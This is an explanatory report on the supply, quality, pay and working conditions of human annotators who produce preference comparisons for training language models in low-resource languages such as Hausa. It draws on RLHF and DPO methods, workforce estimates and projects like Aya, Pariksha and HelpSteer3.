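# Annotators for preference training in low-resource languages: supply, quality and working conditions

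## What does preference training need from people?

Preference training is a late stage in building an AI language model, in which developers adjust the model towards the kinds of answer that people have judged better. These judgments come from annotators, most of whom are paid. Each judgment, called a comparison, is one annotator's choice between two or more answers to the same prompt. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) points out that large sets of comparisons exist for only a handful of languages. It is much less clear whether speakers of the world's other languages, of which there are about 7,000, could supply comparisons of their own, how reliable these would be, and on what terms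 people would do the work.

### From one choice to a trained model

Aya, a public collection of prompts in many languages, includes a question written by a native speaker of Hausa, a West African language: *Mene DAHU?* ("What is dahu?"). Dahu is a Hausa food made from millet. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) put the question to a fairly small open model that they had trained on Hausa examples. It replied in fluent Hausa that DAHU is an organisation responsible for looking after animals. Google's Gemini, the language model they used to rate answers in place of a person, marked the reply as helpful and high in quality. Now suppose that an annotator in Kano sees this reply beside the correct answer and picks the correct one. A real preference dataset holds thousands of comparisons like this.

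A model has to produce answers worth comparing before people can compare them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they built OpenAI's InstructGPT, using a method that became standard. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, and trained the GPT-3 model to imitate answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. This step probably matters more in Hausa than in English. Before its Hausa training, Lemofouet and colleagues' model answered the dahu question in Chinese, and an annotator can't usefully choose between two Chinese answers to a Hausa question.

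The next step is to collect comparisons between answers. Ouyang and colleagues did this for 33,000 prompts by asking contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so this method produces comparisons quickly, but pairs from one person's ranking are not independent opinions. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the model trained on them fitted those examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Other developers show two answers and a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still updates, Lambert (2025) notes that even an eight-point scale is often reduced to a choice of A or B before training. He also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be incorrect.

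The comparisons then train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would score an answer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, r. Annotators never supply that number. Developers assume instead that the gap between two scores fixes how often people would prefer one answer to the other, according to a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

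Suppose the reward model currently gives the millet answer 1.5 and the animal charity 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, which means that 73 annotators in 100 would be expected to choose the millet answer. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices more probable. It does this by minimising −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. That quantity is 0.31 if our annotator picked millet and 1.31 if they picked the animals. At these scores, mistakenly choosing the animals shifts the gap about 2.7 times as much as correctly choosing millet. If no annotator has heard of dahu and they split evenly, the best fit is a gap of zero, so the reward model learns to score the two answers equally.

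Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict people's choices by dividing their annotators into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices in the group left out and 72.4% for the annotators whose choices they had trained on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. No person supplies a label at this point. Developers do not maximise the score alone, however. They maximise

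r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model now gives to that answer, and π_start(y|x) the probability that it gave before this step began. The second term is a penalty for drifting, and β sets its strength. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, it holds the model near the sort of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing into a single high-scoring reply.

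Developers can then repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved model's answers. According to Lambert, Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages. A developer that works this way needs annotators it can go back to, as well as old judgments.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's reward as β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that cancels when the two answers in a pair are compared. With this reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, training on each comparison raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

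With either method, a model learns from a comparison only what separates the two answers. After Lemofouet and colleagues ran DPO on 3,000 Hausa pairs about safety, the share of harmless prompts their model wrongly refused fell from 40.5% to 11%. But its Hausa got worse. The AI judge rated about a third of its replies to harmful prompts as medium or high in quality before DPO, and about 95% as low afterwards. Adding 7,000 more pairs did not change the refusal rate. The researchers' explanation is that the extra pairs mostly compared one safe answer with another, and that DPO doesn't reward fluency in itself. This seems plausible, but the experiment covers one model, and the scores come from the same AI judge that passed the animal charity.

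### Text, comparisons and annotators

A low-resource language is one with little text or labelled data for training AI, however many people speak it. However, *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), an analysis of 150 papers about such languages, found no agreed criterion. Researchers most often cited a lack of labelled data, but some meant few speakers, few experts, missing software or a lack of money. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian languages, classes over 90% of the world's 7,170 languages as low-resource. Because the term is so broad, it helps developers to ask what a particular language lacks.

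The missing resource may be text, from which a model learns a language before any annotator is involved. Hausa has newspapers and radio, including services from the BBC and Deutsche Welle, yet Muhammad, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) found in *HausaNLP* that open collections of Hausa text are few, scattered and hard to access. In many Indigenous communities of the Americas, people chat and use technology in English or Spanish, so text in their own languages is never written in the first place.

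Comparisons are even scarcer. The table lists the sizes of some well-documented datasets. *mR3* (2025), a project on multilingual reward models, provides the figures for HelpSteer3 and for Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. *IndoPref* (2025) is an Indonesian dataset written and judged by fluent speakers.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT comparisons | 2022 | 33,000 prompts, 4–9 answers per ranking | over 96% English |
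| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2024 | about 70,000 prompts, 2 answers each | English |
| Arena human preference | 2025 | about 140,000 votes | 126 languages, 52% English |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | about 40,000 pairs | 13 languages |
| IndoPref | 2025 | 522 prompts | Indonesian |
| HausaSafeLM | 2026 | 10,000 pairs | Hausa, translated from English |

The Arena set covers 126 languages, but English, Polish, Russian and Chinese account for 74% of the votes, leaving an average of about 300 for each of the others. Indonesian, which has well over a hundred million speakers, got 522 prompts. HausaSafeLM is larger, but Lemofouet and colleagues built it by running part of PKU-SafeRLHF through Google Translate and having people correct 3,000 of the 10,000 examples. The original preferences were about English answers. Frontier companies may well hold much more data than this, but Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues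 note in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) that most of them do not disclose their preference data.

Someone who speaks a language can work as an annotator only if they read it easily, understand what the prompt is about, and have a device and an internet connection, and if a recruiter can find them. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* quotes researchers who found that elders hold the most valuable knowledge of some Indigenous languages but may have the least access to the technology for passing it on. Cherokee is short of speakers altogether, with around 2,000 among 300,000 Cherokee people.

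A language with fifty million speakers can have all three shortages at once. If its speakers go to school and deal with officials in English or French, they will write little in their own language and many will read it slowly. If no developer has ordered comparisons in it, nobody has had a reason to recruit and train people to make them. Hausa has far more than fifty million speakers. Muhammad and colleagues count 120 million first-language and 80 million second-language speakers, though other estimates are closer to 100 million in total. They found only one dataset for detecting threats and other toxic language in Hausa, with about 801 posts.

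### Who supplies the annotators

Most large developers buy annotation from a vendor, a company that supplies annotators or labelled data. The vendor may have its own workforce or subcontract the work. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling by SOMO, a Dutch research centre. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries.

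Instructions come mainly from the top of this chain. Lambert describes the developer and vendor agreeing on long documents, full of corner cases and priorities, before work begins. A smaller contract is worth about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The contract sets what the developer pays the vendor, but the annotator's pay depends on who hires them.

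An outsourcing firm hires employees, sets their wages and puts human supervisors over them, often in an office. Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Nairobi, worked this way for Meta until April 2026. The client can still monitor these employees closely. One Sama employee told Arends that her team did everything in Meta's software, and that Meta's system tracked output and bathroom breaks while Sama's system recorded attendance.

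Online platforms such as Outlier, which the vendor Scale AI owns, sign up independent contractors and usually pay them for each finished task. Software hands out the tasks and monitors the work, and the platform sets the rate. According to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, former Scale AI employees said that pay on its Remotasks platform changed like a taxi app's surge pricing, depending on how many annotators were free and how fast the client needed the data. Some Kenyan annotators on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it or which developer would use their labels.

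Social enterprises such as Karya, in India, take on similar work with the stated aim of raising workers' incomes. They can set their own minimum pay, but they have to find clients who will cover the cost, and the client still decides what the task is.

Having annotators in a country doesn't mean that they are available to work in its languages. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, identified 17 firms operating across 43 of the continent's 55 countries, and found that they mostly serve North American and European clients. A firm in Nairobi could presumably assign some of its staff to Swahili. But in Lambert's experience, vendors prioritize clients with large budgets and influential brands, and a university group that wants two thousand comparisons in a small language has neither.

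### What human comparisons are for in 2026

When Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, only human judgments were good enough to train on. Now, where a computer can check an answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, developers reward the model for correct answers without using anyone's preferences. For many other prompts, an AI judge can compare the responses. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent.

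People still compare answers when quality is hard to define or check. According to Lambert, preference training mainly contributes style, meaning tone, format, warmth and other small things that make one correct answer better than another. Some researchers have had good results from sending difficult items to people and the rest to an AI judge, and Nvidia has trained several models on a mixture of human and AI feedback. People also compare finished models to evaluate them, as Arena's visitors do. Elsewhere, paid human work has shifted towards writing prompts and very hard tasks. Lambert reports that companies across the industry regard human data as a real advantage over competitors, although he knows of no study that has measured the right balance of human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks.

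His rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments are consistent but biased. The dahu question is a possible example in Hausa. Two of Lemofouet and colleagues' models gave fluent but different wrong answers, and the AI judge rated both as helpful. One prompt cannot establish how often this happens. But more verdicts from the same judge would probably repeat the error, whereas a group of Hausa speakers, however much they disagreed about style, would probably include someone who had eaten the dish.

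## How many people could supply feedback in one language?

Published counts of people who do this kind of work cover a country or the whole world and provide very little information about languages. The most practical way to estimate the supply in one language is therefore to start with its number of speakers and narrow that down to those who could do the work. The global and national figures are still worth examining first because they are easily mistaken for estimates of that supply.

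### The World Bank's 154 to 435 million

The best-known figure is from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (Datta, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used two separate estimates to put the number of online gig workers at between 154 and 435 million, or 4.4% to 12.5% of the world's labour force.

The lower number, 154 million people, is a count of accounts, corrected for people who have several. The team listed 545 platforms and found the number of registered workers for about 60% of them on websites, in press releases and in other reports. For the rest, it trained a model to predict the number from web traffic. Workers in the team's surveys had accounts on 1.83 platforms on average, so it divided the total by 1.83. Many of the 154 million do little or no work. The team also used traffic to estimate the number of active workers at about 52 million, although the chapter's conclusion gives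 60 million. It considers 154 million an underestimate because it had little data on Chinese platforms.

The upper number, 435 million, comes from a survey. In mid-2022 a polling company showed a questionnaire to internet users in 17 low- and middle-income countries when, for example, they mistyped a web address. Of the 7,015 people who completed it, 956 had found at least one short online task or job through a website or app in the past 12 months. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's internet users, extended the result to other countries according to their traffic to gig platforms, and added 22 million people for North America from an older study. China accounts for about 150 million of the total.

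The World Bank team checked this method against Vietnam's labour force survey and applied the same shares to the Philippines. For people whose main work is online gigs, the two approaches agreed to within about 20%. When the team included everyone who did gigs on the side, its own estimates were more than four times higher than those based on the labour force survey. The top of the range therefore looks much less reliable than the survey method's estimate of 132.5 million main gig workers.

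Both ends of the range count online gig workers of all kinds, though readers often take them for counts of data workers. Datta and colleagues divide online gig work into eight types, which include software development, logo design, translation, bookkeeping and legal consulting. Image tagging and similar jobs belong to one type, microtasks, along with filling in surveys. An earlier study that the team cites put microtasks at $0.1 billion of a $2 billion market in 2013. Their share of workers was probably larger than that 5%, since each task pays so little, and it may have grown. The sociologist Antonio Casilli argues in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (2023) that gig work is shifting towards microtasks and machine learning. The range also leaves out annotators who did not get their work through a gig platform, such as Sama's employees in Nairobi.

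### India, Kenya and the Philippines

India has the closest thing to a count of annotators. Eco-Business' *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South*, from early 2023, gives an estimate of 50,000 freelancers on international platforms and 20,000 full-time annotators in outsourcing firms. The Wire's *India's Data Workers* gives the same two numbers for 2024, citing a newspaper report that credits the staffing company TeamLease. It seems unlikely that neither number changed during the boom that followed ChatGPT, so the 2024 figures are probably the earlier estimate with a new date. India's IT industry body, Nasscom, sees potential for up to a million workers by 2030, but it promotes the industry, and its forecast includes part-timers.

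*Behind the AI boom, the armies of overseas workers in 'digital sweatshops'* (Tan and Cabato, 2023) cites informal government estimates that more than 2 million people in the Philippines do "crowdwork". This figure and India's must measure different things, because if all 2 million were annotators, the Philippines would have nearly 30 times as many as India with less than a tenth of the population. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, gives a narrower figure of tens of thousands of Filipinos who moderate content for Western platforms.

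Kenya appears to have no national count of annotators. The country's Data Labelers Association had 1,100 members in June 2026, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), and its vice president said it had met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months. If that figure is right, it suggests a workforce of at least tens of thousands. Fairwork (2025) mentions a million jobs in IT-enabled services, but these are jobs President Ruto has promised.

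Better numbers would be hard to get. Outsourcing firms often sign contracts that limit what they can disclose, and Casilli told Rest of World (*How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, 2025) that people inside a big company sometimes don't know how many workers it has. Platforms could count their accounts, but more than one person may use the same account. Dinesh Raj, an engineering graduate in the south Indian city of Salem, told Eco-Business that he sometimes rents out his Amazon Mechanical Turk login to other workers.

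Even a perfect national count of annotators would not show how many give feedback in a particular language. A Kenyan who outlines pedestrians in dashcam video, or compares chatbot answers in English, counts the same as one who judges answers in Swahili.

### How much work is in one dataset?

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons in one language, each judged by three people, and each judgment takes five minutes. The job then takes 25,000 hours, or 25 hours each for 1,000 people. Wages come to $125,000 at $5 an hour and $700,000 at $28. Both rates are illustrative, and annotators' actual pay varies widely.

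The five minutes is also an assumption, and the hours and cost rise in proportion to it. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Someone who reads 200 words a minute needs two minutes to read a pair of 200-word answers, plus time to compare them. Someone who learned to read in English or French and reads 80 words a minute in their first language needs five minutes for the reading alone. If the true average is ten minutes, the job takes 50,000 hours.

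Prices give a rough check on the figure of five minutes per comparison. Five minutes of an annotator's time costs 42 cents at $5 an hour and $2.33 at $28 an hour, while Lambert estimates that a comparison costs a dollar or more. That price also has to cover the vendor's recruiting, checking and profit, so five minutes is not absurd.

A project can choose to collect fewer than 100,000 comparisons, however. That number is ten times the size of HausaSafeLM and more than twice the size of HelpSteer3-Preference across all its languages. At the same pace, the 2,000 comparisons a university group might want would take 500 hours and cost $2,500 in wages at the lower rate. Twenty people could finish them in a few weeks of part-time work.

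### From speakers to annotators

The next step is to estimate how many speakers could do the job. Every share in this table is an assumption.

| Step | Share who remain | From 1,000,000 speakers | From 100,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the language well | 40% | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| Have a suitable phone | 50% | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Would pass a screening test | 20% | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Are willing to do the work | 5% | 2,000 | 200 |
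| Hours each, for 25,000 in total | | 12.5 | 125 |

A language with a million speakers could supply twice the 1,000 people needed. A language with 100,000 speakers would have only 200 people able and willing to do the work, and each would have to work 125 hours to complete the same order. The Egyptian online data workers surveyed for *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) spend an average of 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. At that rate, the order would take about one week in the larger language and about ten in the smaller one, or longer if people spend part of those hours looking for tasks. To finish within a six-week contract, a vendor would need 21 hours a week from each of the 200 people, but only 29% of the online gig workers in the World Bank team's survey worked more than 20 hours a week.

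The calculation could give results that are too low or too high. Multiplying the shares is correct only if each one describes the people left after the previous step. If 40% and 50% are shares of the whole population, the result is probably too low, because people who read well are also more likely to own a good phone. If all of them owned one, a million speakers would yield 4,000 annotators. The results are too high if the shares describe only adults, because a language's speakers include children. If half of the speakers are children, the correct results are half as large.

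Of the four shares, willingness matters most because it has the most room to grow. Halving any share halves the number of annotators, but the possible increases differ widely. Universal literacy would multiply the number by 2.5, and a phone for everyone would double it. If everyone passed the screening test, the number would rise fivefold, but the test would then be useless. Willingness could in principle rise twentyfold. It is also the share about which the least is known, and the one a developer can most easily influence, by paying more or offering better work.

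The World Bank survey gives a crude proxy for this share: 956 respondents (13.6%) had done online gigs. But having done a gig is different from being willing to compare chatbot answers, and the team chose the 17 countries partly because they have large shares of the gig market. With 13.6% instead of 5%, the million speakers yield about 5,450 annotators. If 13.6% is four times too high, as the check against Vietnam's labour force survey might suggest, they yield about 1,360. So 5% is a reasonable guess for a country with an established gig economy, but it may be much too high where few people have ever earned money online.

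The table is harder to apply to real languages, because surveys usually report literacy and phone ownership by country or region rather than by language. A Nigerian who counts as literate may also read English more easily than Hausa. Still, the table's assumed shares would leave 240,000 potential annotators among Hausa's estimated 120 million first-language speakers. That figure would have to be more than 240 times too high for Hausa to fall short of 1,000 annotators. Its shortage of comparisons must therefore have other causes, such as a lack of orders, money or recruiters.

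By contrast, Cherokee's roughly 2,000 speakers would yield four annotators, each with 6,250 hours of work, or more than three years of full-time employment. Even if every speaker read the language well and had a phone, there would be only 20 annotators. No plausible change to the shares would make 100,000 comparisons a sensible goal for Cherokee, although a few hundred might be.

Between these extremes, the shares in the table imply that a language needs about 500,000 speakers to supply 1,000 annotators. If a language has fewer speakers, a developer can order fewer comparisons, ask each person for more hours, or try to make more people willing to do the work.

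### Would higher pay bring more people?

The elasticity of labour supply is the percentage change in the number of workers for each 1% change in pay. With an elasticity of 2, a 10% raise brings in about 20% more workers.

On Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for a few cents each, higher pay attracts few extra workers. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) reanalyses several experiments on the site. In one, researchers offered 1,800 workers the job of marking a product review as positive or negative. They split the workers into three groups of 600 and showed each group only its own rate. At 3 cents 357 people accepted, at 4 cents 351, and at 5 cents 371. Two-thirds more pay therefore brought in 4% more people. In another experiment, 52% of workers accepted a brainstorming task for no pay and 69% accepted it for 25 cents.

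Dube and colleagues also examined about 645,000 batches of tasks posted on the site between 2014 and 2017. They used machine learning to adjust for differences between the tasks, then measured how much faster the better-paid batches disappeared. The adjustment may have missed some differences, but this method and the experiments both point to an elasticity of about 0.1.

Labour supply responds much more to pay in other kinds of work. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) collected 73 studies in *Monopsony Makes it Big* and found a median elasticity of 1.9, with Mechanical Turk near the bottom. In one of the cleanest experiments, the Mexican government randomly varied the wages it offered during a recruitment drive, and the elasticity was 2.15. Recruiting annotators from scratch in a new language is probably more like this drive than like posting a task to people who are already browsing for one.

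If the developer doubled the pay for annotators in the small language in the table, their number would rise from 200 to 214 with an elasticity of 0.1, or to almost 750 with an elasticity of 1.9.

There are reasons to expect an elasticity well above 0.1. The Mechanical Turk experiments measured whether existing users took a particular task, usually within a short time, so they could not show whether better pay would persuade new people to sign up. Caldwell and colleagues suggest that short time horizons may explain why experiments tend to produce low estimates, and cite a study in which the long-run elasticity was more than three times the short-run one. But most of these studies measure what happens when only one employer raises pay, and some of the extra workers come from competitors. If two developers both wanted comparisons in the small language, they could outbid each other without adding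 many annotators to the total. None of the experiments described here involved annotators in a low-resource language, so the range remains wide.

At an elasticity of 1.9, finding 400 people instead of 200 would require a raise of about 44%, from $5 to $7.20 an hour. The total hours stay the same, so the wage bill rises from $125,000 to $180,000, which may well be worth paying to finish in five weeks instead of ten. At an elasticity of 0.1, the same formula gives a wage of more than $5,000 an hour. That figure is not a literal estimate, but it implies that a developer in this position would do better to spend the money on finding and training people.

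### Keeping annotators between orders

After ten weeks, the small language's 200 annotators run out of work. Unlike people who compare answers in English, they may have no other client to turn to. The next order could come in three months or never, and they still have to pay rent in the meantime.

Even the largest centres have this problem. When Meta ended its contract with Sama in 2026, more than 1,000 people in Kenya lost their jobs. WageIndicator reports that many of the workers the Data Labelers Association met afterwards planned to switch platforms or leave Nairobi. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, kept his job but didn't know whether he would still have it in a month or two. Employers outside the industry don't value his experience.

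Short engagements are normal in this work. GIZ describes workers across Africa and Asia on contracts of less than six months, and most of the Egyptians whom Raymond and colleagues surveyed had used their platforms for less than seven months. Their incomes also varied so much that, in the largest group, the typical swing in monthly earnings over three months was bigger than the average month's earnings. Nearly half of the respondents had another job, which helps protect them from unstable income but makes it harder for a developer to call them back at short notice.

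Suppose half of the 200 are no longer available when a second order arrives. If one applicant in five passes the screening test, the developer has to test 500 people to replace 100. This is only an inconvenience in a language with millions of speakers. But in the small language, the original 200 were everyone able and willing to do the work, so the developer has to persuade people who declined the first time or lower the pass mark. This would be especially awkward for a developer that collects comparisons in stages, as Meta did for Llama 2.

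Spreading the order over a year would help people stay in practice, but it would give each of the 200 only about 2.4 hours of work a week, worth $12 at the lower rate. Few people would turn down another job for that. The alternative is to hire a small permanent team. Fourteen people working full time could do 25,000 hours of work in about a year, and Ouyang and colleagues used only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. A team of 14 would be far easier to keep than 200 part-time workers, but the model would learn the preferences of only those 14 people.

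## How have projects recruited annotators in many languages?

To collect human feedback in many languages, public projects have asked for volunteers, paid rural workers and hired vendors. Chat services also get feedback from their own users. The recruitment method largely determines which languages end up with data, often more than the number of speakers does.

### Volunteers

OpenAssistant, an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, relied on unpaid volunteers. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 people used its website to write prompts, answer them in the role of the assistant, rate messages and rank replies. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 ratings. Most of the quality control happened after people had started contributing. Volunteers flagged one another's spam, moderators deleted bad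 messages, and a leaderboard rewarded people whose work others rated highly. The team also banned users who pasted in answers from ChatGPT.

The volunteers ranked replies that other people had written, while Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked a model's answers for InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this difference partly explains why RLHF improved their models less consistently. Models and people presumably make different mistakes, so a reward model trained on human replies may not detect a model's typical errors.

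By OpenAssistant's own count, about 71% of its messages are in English or Spanish. Spanish has so many because prominent people in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community publicised the project. Basque, which has fewer than a million speakers, got 947 messages, while Bengali, with well over 200 million, got 82. There are none in Hindi, Swahili or Hausa. The number of messages in a language seems to have depended on whether somebody with an audience asked its speakers to take part.

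A small number of very active contributors supplied a large part of the dataset. Of the 270 people who answered a survey on the project's chat server, 89% were men, and the median age was 26.

Aya, the collection that includes the Hausa question about dahu, reached much further. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long project in which 2,997 people from 119 countries registered as volunteers. The project produced 204,114 prompts with answers in 65 languages, 31 of them low-resource. Volunteers edited and rated one another's work, but the dataset contains no comparisons, only written examples, which developers use before preference training. It is therefore better evidence of whom a volunteer project can reach than of how well volunteers would compare answers.

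Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, received the most contributions, with 14,597, and English made up only 2% of the total. Some of this reach came from practical decisions, such as making the website work on phones, which 46% of users relied on. At first people could sign in only with Discord, a chat service, but the team added Google sign-in after learning that Discord was inaccessible or little used in some countries. Each language also had its own leaderboard. Singh and colleagues do not know why some groups stayed motivated for the whole project and others did not.

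Many languages had very few annotators. At least half of the 65 languages had 15 or fewer, and in 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote all the examples. Zulu and Sindhi each had just one person writing all their examples, although both languages have millions of speakers. The average volunteer contributed on only five days.

With so few people, one person's misunderstanding can affect a large part of a language's data. One contributor to the English, Somali and Standard Arabic collections submitted 3,684 items, entering part of a text as the prompt and the rest as the reply instead of writing a question and its answer. In a preference dataset, one annotator with an unusual idea of a good answer could do similar damage, and nobody would notice unless a second person judged the same pairs.

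### Rural workers with smartphones

Karya, an Indian social enterprise, pays people to do annotation work on their phones. According to Microsoft, it began as a research project at the company's Bengaluru laboratory in 2017 and became independent in 2021. It recruits in every Indian state, with a focus on rural and marginalised communities. The DRK Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, says that Karya finds workers through more than 200 partnerships with local NGOs, the Indian government and others. Partners that people already know can reach speakers who would not come across a gig platform.

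Karya's best-documented work on language models is *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024). Karya's workers evaluated 30 models in ten languages: Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Kannada, Marathi, Odia, Bengali, Gujarati and Punjabi. They made 90,990 judgments; about 65,000 were comparisons, and the rest were scores for single answers. All the workers were native speakers, and Karya trained them for the task.

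Native speakers first wrote 20 questions in each language from scratch instead of translating them from English. Five were about health, five about money and ten about local culture. One of the Telugu questions asks why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. Each model then answered the questions. The researchers cut the answers to 300 words because the workers would be reading them on a smartphone, as Watts and colleagues explain in an earlier report on the project.

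The app showed a worker the question and two answers, without the models' names. The worker chose the first answer, the second or a tie, and then recorded a spoken reason. Three people judged every pair, and the majority decided the result. If all three disagreed, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

In Hindi, the 20 models form 190 pairs, which makes 3,800 comparisons over 20 questions. The team repeated 10% of these with the answers in the opposite order, for a total of 4,180. On the repeats, annotators reached the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average.

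This design is good for ranking models, but it would produce a narrow training set. All 65,000 comparisons concern the same 200 questions, whereas Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. The 300-word limit also means that the comparisons don't show what people want from a longer answer. A developer could use the same app and workers with many more questions and fewer models.

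Watts and colleagues measured inter-annotator agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It averaged 0.54 for comparisons, with 0.57 on health and money and 0.50 on culture. Some of the disagreement about culture is probably genuine, since people in different districts may well have different customs in mind. Most of the workers were also new to working with a language model's answers, and some said that the many grammatical errors in the Odia and Tamil answers made them hard to read. In the pilot, agreement was lowest in Hindi, the largest of the languages, and Watts and colleagues improved the instructions afterwards.

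Karya paid 10 rupees per item, and each item took about five minutes, so workers earned about 120 rupees an hour, or about $1.44 at 2024 exchange rates. The DRK Foundation says that Karya's workers make $5 an hour, but they would have had to finish an item every 86 seconds to earn that much on Pariksha. Each judgment cost about 12 cents in wages, far below Lambert's market price of a dollar or more. The 12 cents excludes Karya's training and recruitment costs.

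The researchers tested safety with a set of Hindi prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. They showed none of the replies to Karya's workers, citing "ethical concerns". They do not elaborate, but the task would have meant reading abusive text repeatedly. GPT-4 judged the replies instead. The team also searched the replies for words on a list of Hindi terms of abuse, but the list contained mostly the basic form of each word and missed many other forms.

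This decision spared the workers, but it left Pariksha with no human safety judgments in any of its ten languages and AI safety judgments only in Hindi. A developer who followed the same policy would have to get safety comparisons from somebody else or translate them from English, as Lemofouet and colleagues did for Hausa.

There is some evidence that Karya's model makes more people willing to do such work. In its 2024 report, Karya describes a randomized trial with J-PAL, a research network that studies poverty, in which Karya's high wages and flexible hours tripled the share of women who took up a job. The trial tested pay and flexibility together, so it doesn't show the effect of higher pay alone.

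Karya has since moved towards harder tasks. In February 2025, it started a training programme that runs alongside paid work and prepares people for more complex assignments. By mid-2026, Karya was working with Anthropic to evaluate conversational AI for farming and law, using both community members and experts. A fluent speaker without training could easily prefer the wrong answer, particularly on legal advice.

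### Commercial vendors

Nvidia used two vendors for HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI supplied annotators for English prompts on general topics, science and programming, and Translated, a translation company, supplied them for prompts in 13 other languages. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, count more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, although their list seems to include Britain and Greece twice each, under different codes.

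Only 8,063 of the dataset's 40,476 pairs are in the 13 languages, and the rest are in English. Chinese accounts for 30% of the 8,063, followed by Korean, French and Spanish with about 10% each. Indonesian has the smallest share at 2.1%, or about 170 pairs. The dataset includes no African or South Asian languages.

The vendors did have annotators in Africa and South Asia. About 20% of the annotators for programming were in India and 15% were in Egypt, but the dataset contains neither Hindi nor Arabic. The multilingual group included people in Benin, Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania, who must have been working in French or another of the 13 languages. Nvidia took its multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023, and kept roughly the same proportions of languages, so in 2024 there was no work for annotators in languages that few of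 those users had typed in.

Translated's annotators had to be fluent in the language they judged. They also had to know English, because Wang and colleagues asked them to explain every choice in writing, in 10 to 50 English words. English explanations are easier for an American team to check, but requiring them excludes anyone who speaks only the language being judged. Pariksha's annotators gave their reasons aloud, so they didn't have to write in any language.

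Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". They could search the web but not use a language model, and were told to mark down answers in the wrong language. Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest judgments, and discarded the pair if even these were more than two points apart. On the multilingual pairs that remained, kappa was 0.857. This isn't comparable with Pariksha's 0.54, because they had already removed the worst disagreements and used a version of kappa that penalises small differences only lightly.

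The two vendors' annotators also used the scale differently. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were simpler. If training was the cause, a developer who used the strength of each preference could mistake the effect of a vendor's training for a difference between languages.

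The hourly rates that Translated and Scale AI pay are not public. Translated says its active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage, and Scale AI says it adjusts pay for skill and the regional cost of living.

| Project | People | Size | Pay | Largest language | Smallest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | over 13,500 | 161,443 messages | none | English, 45% | Slovak, 19 messages |
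| Aya | 2,997 registered | 204,114 prompts with answers | none | Malagasy, 7% | Kurdish, 79 items |
| Pariksha | – | 21,690 pairs, plus single answers | 10 rupees per item | Hindi, 19% of pairs | Marathi, 1,452 pairs |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | 40,476 pairs | local minimum wage or more (Translated) | English, 80% | Indonesian, about 170 pairs |

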